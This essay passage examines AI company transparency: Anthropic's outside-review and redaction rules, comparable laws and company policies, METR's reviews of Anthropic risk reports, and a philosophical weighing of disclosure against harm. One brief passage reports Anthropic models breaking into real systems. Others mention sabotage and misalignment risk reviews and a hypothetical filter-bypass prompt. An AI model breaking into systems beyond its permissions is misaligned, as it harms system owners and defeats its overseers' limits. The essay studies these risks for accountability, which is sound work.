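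Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report only if two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is improving about twice as fast as it otherwise would and automation is a plausible cause. Second, the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether she agrees with it. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the official responsible for the policy can decide that a report meets this description. The Trust can also ask for a public or private review of any report.

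This rule makes outside review compulsory only in a narrow set of cases. A model that could help build a biological weapon but was mediocre at AI research would not trigger a review, however much of the report Anthropic redacted. Anthropic also decides whether its model has crossed the research threshold, and outsiders have begun to dispute its judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. If she is right, a heavily redacted report on such models ought to go to an outside reviewer, but the policy doesn't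 require this until Anthropic reaches the same conclusion.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic gave the Trust this power in April 2026. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead and have reasons to be candid. The policy excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic.

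Reviewers see a nearly unredacted version of the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so it can't cut a passage merely because a leak would be damaging. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on both the argument and the redactions. They are to assess whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are good, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against society's, and whether they affect any point on which the reviewers disagree with the report. Reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information.

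This would answer most questions a sceptical reader could ask about a redacted paragraph. But Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, and the terms of METR's published reviews in 2026 gave the company more control.

### What other companies and the law require

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model. It reserved the right to redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety, and did not promise to mark each cut. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework dealt mainly with disclosure to governments. If a model reached one of the framework's critical thresholds and posed a serious risk that Google had not dealt with, the company aimed to tell the appropriate government authorities, and it might also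 tell other outside organisations. Both policies leave more to the company's discretion than Anthropic's does, though Anthropic's is voluntary too.

In practice the companies have sometimes accepted similar terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models. METR explained in its posts about the report that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR also stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise, which tells readers a good deal about the redactions if they trust METR.

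California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. They may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

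California's list of reasons for withholding information is exhaustive, unlike Anthropic's. A developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing delay would have to present it as a trade secret or a threat to security. Developers must also keep the originals, which makes such a pretext riskier because an investigator might later compare the two versions. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

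New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, a developer could publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", but the attorney general and the state's homeland security officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in treating the regulator as the main reader. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the company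 can remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Commission can demand further documents and fine a developer, but a citizen who reads the summary cannot easily find out whether anyone at the AI Office had time to read the full report or understood it.

### METR's review of the February risk report

The best evidence of what a private reader can find comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6 to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around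 it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model, adding that, when questioned, the five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model. In private correspondence, however, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the published sentence was inaccurate, because only 15 people had said after the follow-up that the chance was below 50 per cent. In its original review, METR (2026) called this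 a significant problem with the presentation of the evidence, since Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR had more serious objections to the survey than one missing answer, which doesn't make a model dangerous. The most sceptical answer available was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether all fifteen respondents privately put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a thousand. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent. The wording also hinted at the expected answer, because the question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". And Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

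METR also thought the argument had a gap. Even if a model can't replace researchers completely, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up AI development enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but considered Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Any careful reader could have objected that 16 people was a small sample, but only someone with access to the private correspondence could have learned that one of them had not answered.

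The review also showed that a promise to mark every redaction doesn't cover material that the company never put in the document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read an unredacted version of the report, including five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. The February report had no particular redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic relied instead on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which it summarised but did not include in the document. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that material out.

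The two organisations' non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but Anthropic did neither. METR was allowed to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. When METR learned that Anthropic planned to correct the sentence about the survey, it wrote a second version of its review without that criticism, published both versions and advised people to read the original. If it had published only the second version, nobody outside the two organisations would have known about the mistake.

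### Wider access and heavier redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

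According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits to METR's staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes much the same categories as material that Anthropic can cut from what METR publishes. The difference matters to anyone relying on the review, because an evaluator can say whether the withheld material changes her conclusion only if she has read it.

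Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest. At the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, has this lowest level of access. It is reviewing the chapter of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, which includes the classifier failure, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings on Anthropic's own failure. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

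METR's next review still followed the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR clarified some points and made minor wording changes, but it did not change its conclusions.

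On 5 November, METR published a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with its review of that section of the August report. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed employees. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

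This time Anthropic used its power to redact. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

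thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, gives a fuller statement. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it said that the report fell short of "evidence transparency", the standard Cotra had proposed in September, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. Scripps News also reported disagreement within METR's team, and outsiders who would like to take a side in that disagreement can't see what it was about.

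Anthropic redacted nothing from the May and October reviews but a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR saw far more than it had before. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a reviewer who sees only a summary has little confidential information for the company to remove.

### What each view of transparency would accept

On the instrumental view, a private reviewer is a good substitute for the public if she catches as many errors and gets as many of them corrected. METR's record is encouraging, since it found the missing survey answer and Anthropic prepared to revise its report. The prospect of a private review can also make a company check its own files more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for cases in which its models had broken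 into real systems missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious.

Publication is supposed to bring those kinds of benefit, and Anthropic obtained them without publishing any transcripts. An instrumentalist should welcome that, but should also notice what restricted access leaves out. Six people can't have every relevant specialism, and METR wrote that it lacked the expertise to compare automation in biology or cybersecurity with automation in AI research. Scientists elsewhere can't build on evidence they haven't seen. Reviewers also mostly examine what their contract covers, and METR's review of the February report did not cover the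 biological classifiers.

The November redactions are the hardest case for the reviewer. A company deciding what to withhold may weigh its own losses along with the public harm, and here a method that would help dangerous rivals go faster is also worth a great deal of money to the company. McCandlish may be right about the danger, and he gave the commercial reason openly, but even a scrupulous executive would find it hard to tell which consideration had persuaded him. The reviewer has no sales to lose, so she is in a better position to judge the harm by itself. An instrumentalist would therefore want her to say whether she would have made each important redaction herself.

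Someone who thinks openness is part of legitimate power will care more about the rule for redactions than about any single redaction. Anthropic goes some way towards second-order publicity by publishing its grounds for redaction and marking its cuts. But it is hard to think of information that Anthropic couldn't withhold under these grounds, because they include "other confidential business information" and the list of grounds is not exhaustive. California's closed list is better, although a determined lawyer could classify a lot of information as trade secrets.

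Another difficulty is who writes the rule. Anthropic can change its policy with its own board's approval after consulting the Trust, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. It publishes each version with a record of the changes, but nobody outside the company can block one. Californians can at least press their legislature to narrow the exceptions in SB 53. On the legitimacy view, the same list of permitted redactions has more authority in a statute than in a company's policy, even if a capable reviewer checks the company's redactions.

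Restricted access has the most difficulty satisfying the view that people are owed the information. Suppose the captain of the ferry with the failing bow seal had quietly shown the seal to one passenger, a marine engineer, who then announced that she had inspected the ship and thought the risk was low. The other passengers would have had better reason to stay calm, but they still would not have known about the seal. If the captain owed each of them the truth about the danger, telling only the engineer would not have fulfilled that duty, however honest she was.

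Nobody was owed a working cyberattack, so a redaction that hides one breaks no duty. The evidence on how quickly AI is improving itself is different because it concerns the size of a risk that everyone bears. The public received METR's judgement of that risk without much of the evidence. A defender of the right to know could accept that, for now, the danger of helping reckless rivals outweighs the public's claim to this evidence. She would add that the public still has that claim, so Anthropic should release the evidence once it is too old to help anyone. California's five-year rule would at least ensure that a developer still had the originals of the documents it covers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish them when the danger has passed.

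### Reviewers who depend on the company

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers, and Reuters reported that this worried experts. The reviewers are in a similar position to a fire inspector whose landlord picks her, lets her in and decides whether she may come back next year. That landlord will probably get a friendly inspection. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

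METR has removed the most obvious source of dependence by relying on donations and taking no payment for its reviews. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use, for its evaluations, research and engineering. More importantly, METR exists to study the most advanced AI, and it knows without being threatened that it can't do much of this work if the companies stop giving it access.

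METR's published reviews seem independent of Anthropic. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate at a time when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR suggested that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. These examples are some evidence of independence, but they come from reviews that Anthropic allowed to appear. If a company vetoed the three harshest of ten reviews, the remaining seven would make both the company and its reviewers look good. METR's freedom to announce that a review was under way was therefore very important under the old terms. A reviewer can also soften a draft without leaving a trace if she does it before the company asks.

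Readers have extra reason to believe a reviewer who criticises a company whose goodwill she needs, because she is acting against her own interest, and less reason to believe her when she reassures them. In May, METR's reassurance that the risk was very low rested partly on its own tests and on the public record of a model that anyone could use, so outsiders could check some of it. In November, METR again judged the risk to be low, but Anthropic had redacted some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, so readers have to take the reassuring part of that assessment largely on trust.

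Better terms for reviewers would help. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. An employee who can talk to a reviewer without her manager in the room may mention a problem that isn't in any document. Prompt publication prevents a company from holding back a bad review until after a model's release, though neither it nor private interviews would change who chooses the reviewer.

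When a review falls under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewer. That is better than leaving the choice to the executives whose work is under review, but the Trust is part of the company's own structure. Reviewers would be more independent if a regulator appointed them or drew them by lot from a qualified list. The regulator would need staff who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and many of the people with that knowledge now work for the companies or for the few organisations to which the companies already give access.

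## Whether the answer changes what an AI company should publish

If all the views of transparency led to the same decisions, an AI company could ignore the dispute between them. To see whether they do, suppose that a company holds four pieces of information it has not published:

- a method of retraining its model that makes the model much better at helping with biological weapons. A competent reviewer whom the company did not choose has repeated the test and confirmed the company's conclusions.
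- a score showing that a small model, withdrawn last year, was bad at writing fraudulent emails in Icelandic. Publishing the score would harm nobody, and nobody would read it or act on it.
- the discovery that staff ran a safety test for a year with half the questions missing. The full test gave the same results, so only the company's reputation is at stake.
- a prompt that used to get past a safety filter. The company has since withdrawn every copy of the model, and the prompt works on nothing else.

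| | Openness is only a means | Openness is good or owed in itself | Openness is part of legitimate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining method | Withhold | Withhold, though a reason to publish remains | Withhold, under a public rule |
| Icelandic score | Don't bother | Publish if it costs almost nothing | No duty to publish |
| Botched test | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Old prompt | Publish if anyone would learn from it | Publish | Publish |

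Everyone would withhold the retraining method. The reviewer has already caught most of the errors that outsiders might have found, so publishing it would do little for safety and would help anyone who wanted a weapon. Someone who thinks the public has a claim to the method can accept that the danger outweighs that claim. On the legitimacy view, the company must also announce that it is keeping a secret and publish the rule it is following. If the reviewer were incompetent or a friend of the chief executive, people on every side would want a better reviewer, but they still wouldn't want the company to post the method online.

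An engineer would need an hour to prepare the Icelandic score, and an instrumentalist sees no benefit in publishing it. She might support a general rule of publishing every score, because people who predict that nobody will read something are often wrong, but in this example the prediction is correct. Someone who values openness for its own sake does have a reason to publish the score, but she should also ask what else the engineer could do with the hour. Persad, in *Transparency Trade-offs*, a chapter about health care, argues that we should treat transparency as a finite resource to allocate, not as a right. Making a confusing table about a current model readable would be a better use of the hour, even if openness is valuable in itself.

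A right to know about dangers doesn't cover the score, since a withdrawn model that was bad at fraud endangers nobody. The legitimacy view doesn't require the company to publish the score either, unless the company relied on it in a decision that affected other people.

Everyone would publish the botched test. Publishing it shows outsiders how carefully the company checks its own work, and people can't fairly judge a powerful company that removes the unflattering evidence. A utilitarian might also count the shareholders' losses, but if customers leave because they learned something true, their gains and those of rival firms offset much of the loss. A more serious worry is that staff who expect public embarrassment will stop looking for mistakes. The company can address this by requiring the checks and protecting people who report problems.

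The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013) is a set of guidelines on government secrecy drafted by 22 organisations. It gives embarrassment to a government no weight as a reason for secrecy.

The old prompt no longer endangers anyone, so even a small benefit would justify releasing it. Researchers could use it to check whether the company described the weakness accurately at the time. If they would learn nothing from it, an instrumentalist would care about the prompt no more than about the Icelandic score. But someone who thinks the company owed people the prompt all along would say it no longer has an excuse for withholding it.

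### How much final value would have to weigh

The earlier model of expected harm (*h*) and benefit (*b*) can include transparency's final value as an extra term, *v*. The company should then publish whenever *b* + *v* is greater than *h*.

Suppose that 200 capable people would like to misuse the retraining method, and each has a 2 in 100 chance of trying if the company publishes it. The method would raise the chance that each attempt succeeds by 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack would kill a million people. Publication would therefore cause 4,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that publication has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing an error the reviewer missed, and that correcting such an error would save 20,000 lives on average. Publication would then save 200 expected lives, leaving an expected net loss of 3,800 lives.

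*v* would have to exceed 3,800 lives to reverse the verdict. A defender of publication would have to believe that making this method public was worth that many deaths, apart from anything it achieved. The numbers are invented, and the real ones might be much lower. If the method raised an attacker's chance of success by only a fifth as much, the expected harm would be 800 deaths, and *v* would still have to exceed 600 lives.

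Openness about important matters plausibly has more final value than openness about trivial ones, which would make *v* rise with the danger. Here, though, *v* covers only the openness that publishing the method would add. That addition should be small, because the company has already told the public that the model can be made dangerous and that a reviewer has confirmed it, which is most of what matters to people about the danger.

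If transparency has a small value in itself, *v*, that value changes whether a company should publish something only when the harm of publishing exceeds the other benefits by less than *v*. Suppose *v* is worth ten lives, which is generous, and a company has 1,000 unpublished items, spread evenly from a net benefit of 5,000 lives to a net harm of 5,000. Counting *v* would change the decision about roughly one of them.

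Real test results probably aren't spread so evenly. Publishing most of them would neither kill nor save anyone, so the harm and the benefit are both close to zero. Final value could then settle hundreds of decisions, but little would be at stake in them, as with the Icelandic score.

The final value of transparency could also decide a case in which harm and benefit were both very large and almost equal. But nobody can estimate the effects of publishing a dangerous method to within ten lives, so at most final value could break a tie between rough estimates. Even then, the company has a reason to wait, because publication is irreversible.

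### Rights that exclude costs

A right can affect a decision by ruling out some of the reasons on one side instead of adding weight to the other. For example, a court can't refuse to show a defendant the evidence against her on the grounds that copying it would cost £200, even if she would gain very little from reading it.

*Critiques of transparency* holds that a right makes cost irrelevant. Even if that is true, the costs are mostly money and staff time, so someone could ignore the expense of redacting a file and still refuse to release it because releasing it would get people killed.

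The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles do treat some information as beyond any balancing. A government may never rely on national security to hide gross violations of human rights or to keep a secret prison. It should not conceal that it has nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but this does "not necessarily" extend to details of how it makes them. Elsewhere the principles allow secrecy about the production and capabilities of weapons systems. Their rules without exceptions are worded so that they don't cover instructions for killing large numbers of people.

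Defenders of openness seem to agree on this point. Bruno calls his duties of transparency "qualified", and philosophers who derive such a duty from Ross's list accept that the duty not to harm people can override it. No prominent defender of a right to information appears to claim that it covers a working method for causing mass death. Anyone who did would have to hold that a stranger's claim to read the method outweighs the potential victims' claim not to be killed by it.

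A strict right could still make a large difference to a company. It could require the company to admit that its model is dangerous, even if that cost it a billion-dollar contract. Someone who valued transparency only as a means might count that loss against disclosure, particularly if the contract paid for useful research.

But an admission can lead to deaths, because thieves can learn from it which model to steal. The drafters allow for such cases when they discuss threats to public safety, including those that private companies cause. They say a government should normally publish whatever would help people understand the threat or protect themselves, and may withhold it only in the most exceptional circumstances and for a strictly limited time.

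### What remains when secrecy is justified

Even when a company is right to keep a secret, treating openness as valuable in itself, or as something owed, can still affect how the company keeps it.

The answer affects whether a company needs a reason to withhold information. Suppose that, apart from any value openness has in itself, the company can find no reason to publish or withhold a page of results. If openness is only a means, either choice is acceptable. If openness always counts for something, the company should publish the page, because only withholding needs a justification.

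The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles put the burden of justifying secrecy on governments, which can't meet it just by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. Officials should identify the narrow category the information belongs to and describe the possible harm, including how serious and how likely it is. They should release the rest of the document and disclose at least how much they removed, for instance by estimating the number of pages.

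"Removed for public safety" would fail this standard, and so might the very general justifications that Anthropic expects to give. A company could meet the standard by writing that it had removed two pages on a retraining method that would help people with little training make a biological weapon, and by estimating how likely that is.

A company should not have to prove that a disaster would follow. The principles require "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm", and the retraining method clearly presents one. They are stricter about who may cite national security. A business that does so needs confirmation from a public authority responsible for protecting national security, so an AI company that adopted this rule could no longer make such a redaction on its own judgement.

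A company may also owe people something after it has rightly kept a secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites Ross's view that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person he let down. Breaking the promise wasn't wrong, but he shouldn't behave as though he had never made it.

The same entry discusses a case from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates says it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The borrower can return it once the friend is no longer dangerous. Similarly, a company that withheld a prompt while the prompt still worked should release it once it no longer works.

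The company can commit to later release by naming a date or an event that will end the secrecy, such as the withdrawal of the last copy of a model. Under the principles for governments, nobody may keep information secret indefinitely, and extending secrecy past its normal limit requires a new decision by a different person. This prevents the official who first classified a file from renewing his own decision every five years without much thought.

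The biological method may never become safe to publish, however, because the company can't withdraw the knowledge as it withdrew the model. People would then have to make do with an explanation and perhaps other redress, such as a second independent review at the company's expense. A rule that forced the company to publish the method after 25 years, even if it were still dangerous, would be absurd.

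An explanation may be appropriate even where nobody had a claim to the information. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach will probably still talk to Belinda and help her improve, out of ordinary decency. So a company that ought to explain a redaction did not necessarily owe people the redacted pages.

Withholding information may also leave something to regret, as the earlier test for final value supposed. Regret differs from guilt, which involves believing that one has done wrong. A medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes but has no reason to feel guilty.

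A company's scientists might similarly regret having to keep the retraining method secret, though they were right to do so. Their regret would give them a reason to design the next test differently, perhaps with a harmless task that requires the same skills, so they could publish more of it. If openness were valuable only as a means, and the reviewer had already secured all its benefits, the scientists would have no reason to redesign the test.

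### Whether an instrumentalist can keep the same practices

An instrumentalist can defend most of these practices without accepting that transparency is valuable in itself. She already distrusts interested parties to judge what they should keep secret, so she would make the company justify each secret. The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles recommend written justifications because writing one makes officials pay attention to the specific harm that disclosure would do. Officials who have written down that harm can also tell more easily when the danger has passed.

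Later release is also useful. An executive who knows that outsiders will read the file in five years has a reason not to exaggerate the danger today. Even regret can be useful if it keeps scientists looking for safer ways to publish.

The two views have different implications when a transparency practice has no effect. Suppose an AI company is closing down and has deleted its models. One redaction in an old report is still unexplained, and writing the explanation would take an hour and change nobody's behaviour. An instrumentalist would let the staff skip it, but someone who thinks the company owes its readers the explanation would ask them to write it.

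The difference matters more when a practice stops working. Suppose researchers found that companies' justifications for redactions had become boilerplate that nobody read. If better justifications would take more effort than they were worth, an instrumentalist should abandon the requirement. Someone who thought people were owed reasons would instead demand real ones, and would accept some extra effort to get them. The philosophical dispute has little bearing on what a company should publish about a weapon today, but it could affect whether a disclosure rule is kept after ten years of disappointing evidence.

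### When openness becomes a virtue to advertise

Treating openness as valuable in itself may also help a company avoid questions about results. If it publishes 200 pages that hardly anyone can follow and that make nobody safer, it can tell critics that transparency is good regardless of its effects.

In *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, Pozen sees a related danger in American open-government law. An idea undergoes "ideological drift" when it comes to serve different political ends than it once did. Pozen argues that transparency's supporters unwittingly contributed to this drift by treating transparency as "a primary virtue worth attaining for its own sake". He thinks people should treat it as a means to particular social goods and look closely at the institutions that use it.

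Hudson makes a similar complaint about organisations that promote open governance, at times including his own. They have claimed both that people have a right to openness and that openness improves their lives. He thinks this has left them with unclear and poorly examined ideas about how openness would improve lives, and that some money has gone to the wrong work as a result.

These are good reasons to be wary of companies that praise their own openness, but they don't show that openness has no final value. A two-hundred-page report that outsiders can't understand isn't transparent in the relevant sense, so it lacks whatever final value transparency has. Even a perfectly clear report doesn't excuse a company for releasing a dangerous model.

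A company has less to boast about when transparency is described as a duty than when it is described as a virtue. If it owes the public an account of the risks it creates, it deserves criticism for leaving things out and no special praise for including them, just as people don't usually call a tenant generous for paying rent.

A company can also publish only what suits it. Bruno writes that in September 2016 the FBI published records of its investigation into Hillary Clinton's handling of classified information "in the interest of transparency". Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the bureau had not published its records on the bankers it had declined to recommend for prosecution after the 2008 financial crisis. The FBI's director had defended publication by citing intense public interest, which the financial crisis had surely aroused as well. An AI company that publishes one failure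 in the name of transparency should likewise expect to be asked why it has not published others, and it can answer only if it has a rule for deciding which failures to publish.

Companies could make excuses just as easily if everyone talked only about the results of transparency. The answer recorded for Anthropic about its licensed training data was an argument about results. A company could use the same kind of argument to withhold nearly anything whose benefits were hard to measure.
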